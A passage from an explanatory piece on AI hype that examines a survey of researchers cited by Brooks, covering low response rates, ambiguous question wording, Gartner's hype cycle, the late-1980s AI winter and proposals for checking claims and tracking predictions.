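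Only about 171 of the 475 participants (36%) chose to answer that part of the survey, so the 79% who disagreed represent about 135 people. If everyone had answered, the share who disagreed could have been anywhere from 28% to 92%. Brooks warns readers to keep in mind that people who are annoyed by hype are more likely to answer questions about it.

The wording is a separate problem, because a researcher who thought that the public underestimated AI would also disagree that perception matched reality. Brooks takes the answers to mean that perception was overblown. Other answers suggest that most respondents did mean this, since 74% agreed that hype was driving the direction of AI research. But that question was about how the mismatch was hindering research, which encouraged respondents to assume that it was.

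Brooks also describes five stages that the consulting firm Gartner uses to track many technologies. Expectations rise to a peak after a breakthrough, collapse into disappointment, then recover slowly until the technology becomes productive. In November 2024 Gartner estimated that generative AI had just passed the peak. Astra's launch, with its talk of an AGI era, came almost two years later. Such a curve is easy to draw afterwards but much less useful for telling whether a peak is the last one.

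Some hype ends in a collapse that also hurts sound research. Brooks cites the historian Thomas Haigh, who argues that a hype bubble bursting caused the AI winter of the late 1980s. This risk gives researchers a practical reason to correct their own side's exaggerations. Of the respondents, 78% wanted a joint effort to check claims about AI.

A smaller majority wanted a public, regularly checked repository of predictions. The report gives the figure as 59%, although the two component groups, 40% and 29%, add up to 69%. Such a repository would have included both Musk's robotaxi prediction and Hut's hundred-year prediction, with their dates and conditions.
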